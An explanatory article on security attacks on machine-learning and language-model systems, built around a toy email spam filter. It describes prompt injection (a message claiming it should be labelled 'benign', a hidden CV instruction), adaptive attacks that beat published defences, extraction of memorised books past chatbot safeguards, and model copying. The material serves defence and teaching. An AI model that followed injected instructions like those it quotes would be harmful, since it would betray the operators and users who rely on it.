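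An attack looks the same under all three explanations, but the cause assigned to the vulnerability depends on which one is right. The cause is the model's design under the first, features that the developer let the model learn under the second, and too many features in too little space under the third.

### Training against attacks, and guarantees

The most direct defence is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it the correct answers:

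$$\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell(\theta; x_i + \delta_i, y_i).$$

For the email filter, the inner maximum is easy to calculate. The worst change shifts the score by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the weights' sizes, which is $0.02 \times 50 = 1.0$. Training therefore treats the malicious message that scores 5.8 as if it scored 4.8, and searches for weights that would still block it. One way to do this is to use fewer features. With 300 features and weights of the same size, the worst shift is only 0.3. But the 700 discarded features may have helped classify ordinary mail, so the filter may make more mistakes when nobody is attacking it. Gorton and Lewis list lower accuracy on ordinary inputs among the known drawbacks of adversarial training, along with heavy computation.

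In the 2014 experiments on digits, adversarial training cut the error rate on single-step attacks from 89.4% to 17.9%. When the adversarially trained network was wrong, its average confidence was still 81.4%. Training on random noise of the same size barely helped, because random changes seldom point in a direction that causes errors. These figures concern one weak attack on very simple images. According to Nasr and colleagues, the only training that has produced meaningful robustness repeatedly searches for the most harmful changes as the model learns, and it works only against the kinds of change included in the search.

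A certified defence replaces this uncertainty with a guarantee. For the email filter it takes one line of arithmetic. A message with a margin of 0.8 is safe as long as no feature changes by more than

$$\frac{0.8}{1{,}000 \times 0.05} = 0.016.$$

Nobody can calculate the limit so simply for a large network. One alternative is randomised smoothing, a majority vote over many noisy copies of the input. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each feature, and the model gives the winning answer with probability $p$, no change shorter than

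$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can reverse the vote. The length of a change here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each feature. $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations above the mean below which a normal variable falls with probability $p$.

With $\sigma = 0.25$, the filter blocks about 97.9% of noisy copies of the message that scores 5.8, so $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is about 2.02 and $R$ is about 0.51. Moving all 1,000 features by 0.02 makes a change of length 0.63, so the guarantee doesn't cover the attack, which succeeds. More noise doesn't always help, because it also makes the individual answers less reliable. The developer has to estimate $p$ by running the model many times on each input.

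Guarantees of this kind cover only changes below a certain size. Rewriting a whole message in another style changes most features by far more than 0.02, and the message can still be malicious. For text, nobody has a measure of distance that separates harmless rewording from a change of meaning. This limits how well either defence can protect a language model, which can be attacked with an ordinary paragraph unlike any approved input.

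### Instructions hidden in data

Suppose the company replaces its filter with a language model. For each message, a program creates a prompt with the company's instruction to decide whether the message is malicious, followed by the message itself. A sender writes in the message that the security team has already checked it and that the correct answer is "benign". If the model answers "benign" as a result, the message gets through. This is prompt injection, in which a model follows text from an untrusted source as an instruction.

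Prompt injection differs from a jailbreak, in which the user tries to make a model break its developer's rules. In prompt injection, the attacker may have no access to the model and just leaves text where the model will read it. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, where a job applicant hides a sentence in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it for interview.

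Prompt injection resembles wiley's attack on the search box because both target programs that join trusted instructions and untrusted text into one string. CWE's entry for prompt injection, CWE-1427, follows the naming pattern of its entry for SQL injection. But parameterised queries prevent SQL injection because a database has a parser, a component that works out the structure of a command. The parser does this using only the programmer's text, and wiley's text then fills a slot marked as data.

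A language model has no such slot. It receives one sequence of tokens and predicts the next, and any token can influence the prediction. Developers can put markers around untrusted text, train the model to give priority to the company's instructions, or use a second model to look for attacks. These measures make an attack less likely to work, but the model has only learned from examples to separate instructions from untrusted text, and no mechanism enforces the separation. Removing all influence of the untrusted text would make the model useless, because it has to read the message to judge it. David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never have a complete remedy like the one for SQL injection.

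David C suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using privileges they don't have themselves. Ordinary software can usually be fixed to prevent this. If a language model can't be, the developer has to limit what a confused model can do. One simple rule is to give a model no more privileges than the party whose text it is reading. A model that reads mail from strangers could then not delete files or forward other messages, because no company would let strangers do either.

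This rule makes the product somewhat less useful. People want an assistant that reads a supplier's email and updates the calendar, but the rule would block the update unless a person approved it. The rule has little effect on the company's filter, because the model only needs to answer "malicious" or "benign". The worst a sender can achieve is a wrong answer, which was already possible with the old filter.

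### Defences tested by attackers who adapt

Many published defences for language models have looked almost perfect in their inventors' own tests. These tests often used a fixed list of known attacks, or general attack programs that were not tailored to the defence. A real attacker can study the defence and try something else when an attack fails. Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against this kind of adaptive attack. They used automated searches that adjusted their attacks after each failure, and ran a competition with more than 500 human participants.

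Adaptive attacks succeeded against most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the success rates originally reported for the majority were near zero. Two defences tried to make the user's request stand out from untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained on examples of prompt injection, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Against a model trained to resist jailbreaks, adaptive attacks succeeded every time.

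Separate detectors that screen text for attacks did little better. Attacks got past three of the four more than 90% of the time and past the most resistant one 71% of the time. Many of the successful attacks looked like ordinary office instructions, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of legitimate text. Another defence relied on a test that the attacker wasn't supposed to know about. It failed 76% of the time even against an attack that didn't use knowledge of the test, and 95% of the time once the attacker knew how it worked.

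People were better than the automated search at breaking the defences. On a selection of defences and tasks given to both, the search succeeded in 69% of cases and the participants collectively succeeded in all of them. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power and many attempts, so these percentages don't predict how often a casual attacker would succeed. Ranking the defences would also be unwise, because they were tested on different benchmarks. The researchers still consider detectors worth having, because they stop unsophisticated attacks using few resources. But a low success rate for known attacks is poor evidence that a product is secure.

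### The 2026 proof about guardrails

In June 2026, NIST announced a proof that "there is no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust against adversarial prompts". Guardrails are the rules, filters and monitors that keep an AI system within its operator's policy. If the proof establishes this, some prompt will always defeat them, and nobody can fix the weakness permanently.

The proof appears in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), published in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026. Apostol Vassilev also led the work on NIST's classification of attacks. The paper represents guardrails as a checker, a program that receives a statement and a proposed proof and accepts them only if the proof shows that the statement is true. The main theorem is that for every checker there is a true statement, related to the forbidden prompts, for which the checker accepts no proof.

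The proof uses the statement "every program that outputs $x$ is longer than $n$ bits", where $x$ is a forbidden prompt. Only finitely many programs have at most $n$ bits, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, the statement is true of some of them.

Suppose the checker could confirm the statement for at least one forbidden prompt, with $n$ equal to a million. Someone could write a program that tries every pair of forbidden prompt and proof until the checker accepts one, then outputs that prompt. The program has to contain the number one million, which takes 20 bits, and a fixed set of instructions, which might take 10,000. So a program of about 10,020 bits would output a prompt that supposedly requires more than a million bits. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never confirm the statement when $n$ is that large. The argument adapts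 a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin published in 1974.

The checker can't confirm how long a program must be to produce a certain prompt. But a guardrail only has to determine whether the policy forbids the prompt, and the theorem doesn't make that any harder. For example, suppose a policy forbids every prompt containing the word "zorvex". A simple text search blocks all of these prompts, even though there are infinitely many and no checker can confirm the statement about program length for every prompt where it is true. The proof even relies on a program that can list the forbidden prompts. The theorem therefore doesn't imply Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy.

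A second theorem covers real systems, which accept prompts only up to a certain length. It has the same gap. In one of its two cases, the statement about program length is false for every forbidden prompt, and the checker fails to confirm it simply because it is false.

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, study filters that check the outputs of a model that could produce any finite text. They prove that a program can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can always correctly determine whether an output violates it. A ban on certain phrases is decidable, but a ban on all programs that would ever perform a harmful action is not, because deciding whether a program would do so would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936. For such a policy,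 any filter that blocks everything forbidden also blocks infinitely many permitted outputs.

The theorem still leaves much room for good filters, because infinitely many mistakes can be very rare in practice and it sets no minimum for the average error rate. If outputs have a maximum length, there are only finitely many, so a perfect filter exists in principle as an enormous list of them, although it may be impossible to compile. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) raises a separate obstacle, arguing from cryptographic assumptions that efficient filtering can be impossible. Its argument uses puzzles that nobody can solve in less than a set amount of time. A harmful request hidden in such a puzzle could get past a quick filter, while a model with more time could still read it.

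NIST recommends that developers keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails continually, and prepare to limit the damage and recover when an attack succeeds. The advice is sensible, but the 12 broken defences support it better than the proof does. Following it also leaves the underlying condition in place, just as blocking each new malicious string in wiley's search box would if the owner never adopted parameterised queries.

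Developers can prevent some harms more reliably by controlling actions than by judging text. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can perfectly enforce a ban on specified actions if it can inspect and block every action before it happens. For example, if the company's mail assistant must never send a file outside the company, a few lines of ordinary code can check each recipient's address and block files going to outside addresses, whatever the model has read. The same code can't detect whether a permitted message to a colleague contains a lie that an attacker planted.

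## Models that reveal their training data or can be copied

The original email filter has only two parameters, but even these give something away. Its benign mean is 2, calculated from 100 messages. If someone knows this mean exactly and also knows the scores of 99 of the messages, which add up to 191, the remaining message must have scored

$$100 \times 2 - 191 = 9.$$

Few attackers know that much, but the leak doesn't require a bug. Training calculates the parameters from the examples, so the parameters contain information about the examples, and all of the model's outputs depend on the parameters.

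In membership inference, an attacker finds out whether a particular record was in the training data. This works because training lowers the model's loss on the examples it was trained on. In training-data extraction, the attacker recovers text or images that the model has memorised. An attacker can also copy the model itself by collecting its answers and training another model on them.

### Was this record in the training data?

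In membership inference, an attacker who already has a person's record tries to find out whether it was in the model's training data. If a hospital trained the model on patients with a rare disease, knowing that someone's record was in the training data reveals their diagnosis.

The simplest attack assumes that records with a low loss were in the training data. Some records are easy to predict, however, and have a low loss even in models that never saw them. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, corrected for this with a likelihood-ratio test called LiRA. The attacker trains many models on similar data, some with the record and some without it, and notes each one's loss on the record. The attacker then measures the target model's loss $\ell$ and calculates

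$$\Lambda = \frac{p(\ell \mid \text{trained with the record})}{p(\ell \mid \text{trained without the record})},$$

treating the losses in each group as normally distributed.

Suppose the email company fine-tunes a language model on customers' mail, and an attacker has a copy of an unusual letter of complaint. The attacker's models trained with the letter have a mean loss of 1.0 on it, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Those trained without it have a mean of 1.6 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The company's model has a loss of 1.0, so

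$$\Lambda = \frac{\frac{1}{0.2}\,e^{0}}{\frac{1}{0.3}\,e^{-(1.0-1.6)^2/(2 \times 0.3^2)}} = 1.5\,e^{2} \approx 11.$$

This loss is 11 times as likely if the letter was in the training data. On a standard newsletter, the company's model has a loss of only 0.5. The attacker's models average a loss of 0.50 when trained on the newsletter and 0.52 when not, both with a standard deviation of 0.1. The ratio is about 1.02, which is practically no evidence that the newsletter was in the training data. An attack based on the loss alone would have picked the newsletter before the letter, because the newsletter's loss is lower.

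With a ratio of 11, the probability of membership still depends on what share of such letters was in the training data. If only one in 1,000 was, the ratio raises the probability for this letter from 0.1% to about 1%.

### Why average accuracy misleads

Carlini and colleagues compare two imaginary attacks. The first identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else. The second has a 50.05% chance of being right about any given person. Both are right 50.05% of the time on average, but the first is a serious breach of privacy and the second is practically useless.

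They therefore recommend measuring the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. The tester sets the attack's threshold so that it wrongly flags only, say, 1% of the records that were not in the training data, then measures the share of real members it catches. On one image classifier, the simple loss attack was right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where it should have been most reliable. At low false-positive rates, LiRA caught about ten times as many members as earlier attacks.

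Many papers still report the AUC, the probability that an attack ranks a random member above a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

### Measurements on language models

Many tests of membership inference on language models used older texts as members and texts published after the model's training as non-members. The two groups differ in topic and style, so an attack can separate them without detecting whether the model was trained on them. On some of these benchmarks, classifiers with no access to the model have outperformed the attacks.

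Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, avoided the problem by choosing members at random. They trained over 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters to run LiRA properly. When models were trained once on the amount of data recommended for their size, the AUC stayed below 0.7 and was 0.553 for the largest model. The AUC was 0.753 for a model with 140 million parameters trained once on about 1 million texts, instead of the recommended 7 million. Repeating the data also made the attack stronger. Over ten passes, the AUC for a model of that size rose from 0.573 to 0.797.

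The most realistic test so far used OLMo 2 1B, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes its training data and recipe. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated an official training stage of 50 billion tokens with the same data in the same order, but inserted some documents of their own. They had arranged these documents in 7,814 similar pairs and inserted one from each pair, chosen at random. They compared the resulting model with the institute's released model, which was not trained on the inserted documents.

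No real attacker would have such a good comparison model. Even with it, the attack had an AUC of 0.767 for new documents inserted once, and it identified 3.8% of the training documents at a false-positive rate of 1%. If one in 100 candidate documents had been in the training data, about 96% of the documents it flagged would have been false positives. A refined score identified 8.8%, or 31.4% with a separate threshold for each source of documents. Attacks without a comparison model performed close to chance.

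The evidence adds up over several documents, though. With 13 matched pairs, a statistical test had an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the collection. When Banaei and colleagues inserted scientific papers repeatedly, the attack began to identify most of them as training data somewhere between four and eight copies. The later training that turns the model into a chatbot preserved 89% of the average effect.

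These results are reassuring for someone whose web page appeared once in a huge training set, although the models tested were fairly small. If a company trains a model on a small set of customers' letters, going through the set several times, the model will probably leak more.

### Recovering memorised text

A model may not reproduce a record even when an attack can tell that the record was in its training data. Hayes and colleagues tested the 1,000 texts that LiRA, a membership inference attack, flagged most strongly for one model, 713 of which were in the training data. They could not extract any of these texts with meaningful probability. The easiest to extract would have taken more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

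Other texts are easy to extract. Researchers usually test for this by giving a model the start of a text and checking whether it continues with the original words. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) documented extensive memorisation of some popular books in Meta's Llama 3 models. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, then tested four commercial chatbots, which have safeguards against reproducing such text. They supplied a short opening passage, repeatedly asked for more, and counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words.

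| Model | Share of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* recovered | Safeguards bypassed first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

These are the best single runs, with different settings for each model, so they can't be used to rank the four companies' security. Ahmed and colleagues also chose mostly books they expected to be highly memorised, but most of their experiments recovered 10% or less.

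Safeguards of this kind may only hide what a model has memorised. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three commercial models on a writing task and tested them on books outside the fine-tuning data. The models reproduced up to 85% to 90% of a book. This figure should be read with caution, because it combines 100 attempts per excerpt and counts any match of five words or more. When the models had been fine-tuned on a different author, matches of five to nine words made up 76.6% of the total. But the models reproduced some books in long passages. For GPT-4o, passages of more than 50 words covered 68.9% of *Coraline*, whereas before fine-tuning it produced no match longer than 26 words on any test book. Fine-tuning on artificial stories had little effect, which suggests that the text was already in the parameters. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions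 about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) also stresses that such attacks extract text from earlier training.

A model can also match its training data by guessing well. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares how often a model correctly continues training text with how often it correctly continues similar text that it can't have seen. OLMo 2 32B correctly produced the next ten tokens for 7.54% of Wikipedia passages from its training data, but also for about 1.8% of new passages, so roughly 24% of the apparent extractions were false positives. Failing to extract a text proves little about whether the model memorised it, because, as *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) points out, a model can memorise text that a given method doesn't bring out.

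Vassilev and colleagues distinguish model inversion from the reconstruction of training images. Model inversion produces a typical image of a class, such as a face resembling those in the training data, but does not recover an actual training image. Other methods have reconstructed training examples from the parameters of some neural-network classifiers.

### Copying a model through its answers

If the email filter with 1,000 weighted features shows its scores, a sender can find each exact weight by raising one feature at a time and dividing the change in the score by the change in the feature. After 1,001 test messages, one of them a baseline, the sender has a perfect copy of the filter and can test rewordings on it without alerting anyone. Researchers copied Proofpoint's commercial filter using the scores it put in message headers, a case recorded as CVE-2019-20634. Copying a filter takes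 many more tests if it reveals only whether it blocked a message.

Nobody can calculate a large model's parameters this simply, so the attacker trains another model to imitate its answers, which is called distillation. *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* (2019) reported copying specialised language models for at most about $500 each, without access to their training data.

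Attempts to copy models have since become much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI make similar accusations against six companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They advise developers to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and to alter answers subtly when they suspect copying, though an honest customer would get worse answers if the suspicion were wrong.

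Developers also distil their own models to make cheaper versions, so the method is legitimate. Karim (2026), in *Stealing the mind of a machine*, questions whether copying a rival's model is theft if nobody holds copyright in its outputs. Whether or not it is legally theft, copying violates the security policy of a developer who means to keep a model's abilities private.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new measures cut the amount of data harvested by copiers by about 90% to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) links the drop to restrictions on access to Claude's reasoning, the text it writes before an answer. This text is particularly useful for training an imitator. The figures measure how much data the copiers obtained and don't directly show how good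 their models are.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy, the defence against poisoning that adds noise during training, also protects the training records themselves. Let $M$ be a training procedure that includes some randomness, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one record. $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for all such pairs and every set $S$ of possible results,

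$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S].$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0, including the record makes no difference. If $\varepsilon$ is 1, including it can make any result at most 2.72 times as likely. This limits membership inference. With $\varepsilon$ = 1, an attack with a false-positive rate of 1% can have a true-positive rate of at most 2.7%. The limit applies to every record, however unusual, and to every attack, including those not yet invented. Many practical methods use a slightly weaker definition, which adds a small probability $\delta$ to the right-hand side.

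For the original email filter, the company could limit scores to between 0 and 10. Replacing one of the 100 benign messages then changes the benign mean by at most 0.1. Adding random noise from a Laplace distribution, with an average size of $0.1/\varepsilon$, makes the mean $\varepsilon$-differentially private. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the mean typically moves by 0.1 and the threshold by 0.05, which hardly matters. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the threshold typically moves by 0.5, and the filter makes noticeably more mistakes. With 10,000 benign messages and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the threshold would typically move by only 0.005.

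To train a neural network with differential privacy, the developer limits each example's effect on every training step and adds noise to the step. This reduces accuracy and takes more computing power. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) works out how to balance both against privacy. Google used such calculations for VaultGemma, the largest open-weight language model trained with differential privacy from the start. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports that the model shows no detectable memorisation but is still less capable than models trained without differential privacy.

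Organisations often choose a large $\varepsilon$ to keep accuracy. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of the 2020 US census, which used 19.61. Since $e^{19.61}$ is about 330 million, the formal guarantee is extremely weak. The actual leak may be much smaller, because the formal guarantee is a worst-case limit. Vassilev and colleagues therefore recommend also planting artificial records in the training data and measuring how well an attack can detect them.

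Differential privacy's guarantee weakens when a text occurs several times in the training data. With ten copies, $\varepsilon$ becomes ten times as large, so a factor of 2.72 grows to about 22,000. Differential privacy also does not prevent a model from being copied, because it protects the training data and not the model's abilities.

### Causes in the model and in the service

Removing repeated texts before training, known as deduplication, reduces memorisation and requires fewer resources than differential privacy. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026), the model Comma reproduced the next 50 tokens in 0.9% of attempts for texts that occurred once in its training data and in 48.5% for texts that occurred ten or more times, although only 26 of the test texts were that frequent. Deduplication does not guarantee that the model won't memorise a text that remains, and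 it is hard to do thoroughly. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) notes that a paraphrase can preserve sensitive information without matching the original.

A developer can also limit what the service around the model gives out. The service can withhold scores, block long passages that match known books, or restrict the number of queries per account. Vassilev and colleagues warn that determined attackers with enough resources can get around query limits, and the 24,000 accounts are an example. Such limits still make an attack harder, and the developer can add them without retraining the model.

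Restrictions on a website do not remove memorised text from a model's parameters, so they are useless once someone else has the parameters. Liu and colleagues found that the chat version of Llama-3.1-405B reproduced hardly any text from the test books, whereas the base model reproduced a lot. Fine-tuning the chat version brought most of the text back, and anyone who downloads a model can fine-tune it in this way.

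Copying a model through its answers depends much more on the service. The same email filter is easy to copy if it displays exact scores to anyone who sends 1,001 messages, and much harder if it shows only its verdict and limits each sender to ten messages a day. Membership inference depends on both the model and the service. The record's lower loss comes from the model's parameters, but an outsider can measure it precisely only if the service reveals the probabilities behind the answers. NVIDIA argues that such leaks are flaws in the application, not the model. This is convincing for leaks that rely on unlimited queries, but not for a book that anyone with the weights can recover.

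## Catalogues of attacks and risks made for AI systems

A security team can check the email filter against several published catalogues of known problems. Most of them list attacks, and a few list vulnerabilities or risks. One way to compare them is to look for the same incident in each, such as the one in which the attacker with 20 accounts used the "not junk" button to raise the threshold from 5 to about 5.67. The attack worked because strangers could add labelled examples to the training file and nothing limited their influence. The company has to correct both conditions to prevent a repeat.

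A second case has no attacker. An employee mistakenly labels ten malicious invoices as benign, and a more flexible filter learns to deliver that malware family. Here the company has to correct how it checks its labels.

### NIST's classification of attacks

NIST's classification, by Vassilev and colleagues, sorts attacks by the type of AI system (predictive, like a classifier, or generative, like a chatbot), the stage of the system's life cycle at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goal, access and knowledge. NIST first published it as voluntary guidelines in January 2024 and finalised it in March 2025, adding an index that gives each kind of attack a number.

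The index groups attacks mainly by what they damage, with headings for availability, integrity and privacy. It also has headings for the misuse of generative models and for supply-chain attacks. The supply-chain heading describes the route of an attack rather than its goal.

The poisoned filter is a predictive system, and its attacker wanted it to misclassify certain mail, which is an attack on integrity. For predictive systems, the index lists plain "data poisoning" (NISTAML.013) only under availability, where the aim is to make a model useless in general. Under integrity, the backdoor entry doesn't fit because the 20 messages contained no trigger, and the two clean-label entries don't fit because the messages had false labels. Targeted poisoning (NISTAML.024) comes closest, although the attack also let through everyone else's malicious mail with a score between 5 and 5.67. If the company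 rebuilt the filter on a language model, the incident would be easier to classify, because the generative half of the index lists data poisoning under integrity as well.

Model poisoning has three identifiers for predictive systems, and which one applies depends on the attacker's goal or route. If an outsider who can write to the filter's parameter file sets the threshold to 0 so that the filter blocks nearly all mail, the attack is NISTAML.011, under availability. If they set it to 9 to get malicious mail delivered, it is NISTAML.026, under integrity. If a supplier delivers the file already altered, it is NISTAML.051, under supply chain. Stopping outsiders from writing to the file is the remedy for the first two attacks.

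The mislabelled invoices have no number at all, since the classification excludes failures without an adversary.

NIST (2026) released a draft of the next edition, SP 2400-102e2026, on 9 November and is accepting comments until 18 December. The draft concentrates on agents and adds a separate index of attacks on them. A company would need that index if it let its mail model act on messages, for example by forwarding them or changing a calendar, because a successful attack could do more than produce a wrong label. Vassilev and colleagues keep the earlier arrangement by type of method, stage, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The March 2025 edition remains the latest final version.

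The draft replaces the earlier edition's "AI" with "Super Intelligence (SI)". NIST has only changed its vocabulary, although elsewhere "superintelligence" usually means AI far more capable than people. The draft's summary repeats the 2025 summary almost word for word, with "SI systems" in place of "AI systems". NIST's general topic page from 2017 is now also titled *Super intelligence*.

### MITRE ATLAS

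MITRE, which runs CWE, also maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It follows the pattern of ATT&CK, MITRE's widely used catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. ATLAS lists techniques, or methods of attack, and groups them under tactics, which are the attacker's goals at different stages, such as preparing resources, getting into a system or staying there unnoticed.

MITRE ATLAS is growing quickly. Version 5.0.0 had 15 tactics and 66 techniques, according to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025), and version 5.1.0, released in November 2025, had 16 tactics and 84 techniques, according to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*. The current totals are probably higher, because MITRE added more in February 2026 and has since moved to monthly releases. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) attributes more than 45 new techniques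 and sub-techniques and more than 20 new case studies to a project with companies such as Microsoft and JPMorganChase.

At least five entries concern poisoning, and MITRE's catalogue of defences, D3FEND, reproduces their definitions. *Poison Training Data* covers changing the data or its labels. *Publish Poisoned Datasets* covers putting the poisoned data online for others to download. *Data*, an entry under supply-chain compromise, includes tampering with labels at an outside labelling service. *Erode Dataset Integrity* covers attacks meant to make a dataset less useful and waste its owner's time on corrections. *Poison AI Model* covers changes to a model's weights.

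The team would file the poisoned filter under Poison Training Data, but the definition fits loosely. In that definition, poison gets in through a compromised supply chain or prior access to the system, and a backdoor trigger later activates the hidden vulnerability. The attacker with 20 accounts planted no trigger and used a button that every customer has. Poison AI Model also fits, because its definition includes changing the weights by training on poisoned data. The same incident therefore fits two entries, which erases the distinction between altered data and altered parameters, and that distinction matters a great deal for detection.

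MITRE also grades techniques by the evidence for them. "Feasible" means that a technique has worked in research, and "realized" means that attackers have used it in a real incident. PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes the data, lists Poison Training Data as realized, which is consistent with the attempts on Gmail's spam filter. A team with limited time can use these grades to decide what to test first. The MITRE project has produced scripts for practising attacks, starting with prompt injection against a company's chatbot.

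ATLAS also links techniques to mitigations, which relate more closely to the conditions that make an attack possible. PromptRiskDB lists six mitigations for Poison Training Data. One is an AI bill of materials, a record of the components and data that went into a system. For the email company, this record would show that customers' reports go into the training file, and someone might then question the practice, but the record would not limit how far those reports can move the threshold.

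### The OWASP lists

OWASP, a non-profit organisation best known for its list of the ten most serious risks to web applications, has produced similar lists for AI. Volunteers draw them up, and each entry is a risk. The lists rank the risks from one to ten but do not classify them in any other way.

The machine-learning list, from 2023, consists almost entirely of attacks. Its second entry is data poisoning, and one example is a spam classifier trained on emails with false labels. The eighth entry, model skewing, covers an attacker who shifts the distribution of the training data, for instance by sending false feedback to a system that learns from it. The "not junk" button collects this kind of feedback, so a spam filter poisoned through it fits both entries. The tenth entry, model poisoning, covers changing a model's parameters directly.

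The 2025 edition of the list for applications built on language models instead has a single entry for data and model poisoning. This avoids the overlap but loses the distinction between altered data and altered parameters. A company worried that customer clicks in its training data have been manipulated needs different checks from one worried that a model it downloaded has been tampered with.

The language-model list mixes attacks, harms and conditions. Prompt injection is an attack, while misinformation is a harm that may occur without an attacker. Excessive agency is a condition in which a developer has given a model more functions, permissions or independence than its task requires. This fault is more definite than any in the poisoning entry, and a developer can check a product for it. For example, a developer might find that a mail assistant has permission to delete files it never needs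 to delete, and withdraw that permission.

OWASP also has a longer *AI Security and Privacy Guide*. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an overview of attacks and recommended controls, and advises combining it with a source such as ATLAS.

### The EU's AI Act and a draft standard

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. It lists five threats that providers must take measures against where appropriate: data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. Model poisoning here means tampering with pre-trained components. Confidentiality attacks include membership inference and copying a model through its answers.

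The Act entered into force in August 2024, and under its original timetable, Article 15 was to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk requirements to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. An ordinary email filter is probably not a high-risk system, so Article 15 wouldn't apply to the company in the example.

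Article 15 gives no detail on how to comply. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC are writing a standard for this, prEN 18282. The draft, *Artificial intelligence*, went out for formal comment on 7 May 2026 with a warning that it is not yet a European Standard and may change without notice. The listed publication date is 12 January 2027. Following the draft has no special legal effect. If the EU later cites the finished standard in its Official Journal, providers who comply with it will be presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the Act.

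Under the draft, providers consider measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each problem on the list. Controlling a problem means limiting its consequences over time. Providers may substitute other measures if a technique is not reasonably attainable, but they have to justify this in their documentation. According to the draft, nobody can eliminate all the risks.

The team would classify the poisoned filter as data poisoning. CEN-CENELEC use that term broadly, and include poisoned documents that a trained model looks up while it answers. A provider who reports "data poisoning" under this definition might therefore need to retrain a model or only delete a document.

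Of the five items on the list, only model flaws are not attacks. CEN-CENELEC define a model flaw as a weakness or deficiency in a model's design, architecture, configuration or implementation "that is exploited to compromise" the system. They add in a note that such flaws exist independently of external attacks. The note fits poorly with the definition, which seems to exclude a flaw that nobody has exploited yet, and is closer to MITRE's definition of a weakness.

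It is doubtful whether the mislabelled invoices count as a model flaw, even on the more generous reading. The draft attributes model flaws to algorithmic design choices, implementation errors or insufficient constraints on the model's behaviour, and doesn't mention training data. The filter's design and code may be as intended. A provider might treat the poor labelling as a data governance problem, which the Act regulates separately.

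The draft does have one advantage over a plain list of attacks, because it has separate requirements for identifying vulnerabilities and threats, and then for linking both to measures. For the email filter, the provider would record data poisoning as the threat, the unrestricted "not junk" button as the vulnerability, and a limit on the influence of customers' reports as the measure. The provider has to find the vulnerability without a standard list, though an annex gives examples as guidance only.

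### Attempts at a list of vulnerabilities

In *A Comprehensive Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Taxonomy* (2024), Pispa and Halunen of Finland's National Defence University set out to classify vulnerabilities instead of attacks. They reviewed existing frameworks and found none adequate. They argue that ATLAS is the wrong tool for vulnerabilities because one vulnerability can enable several attacks, so someone classifying it has to pick one entry or duplicate the case. They acknowledge that MITRE didn't design ATLAS for classifying vulnerabilities.

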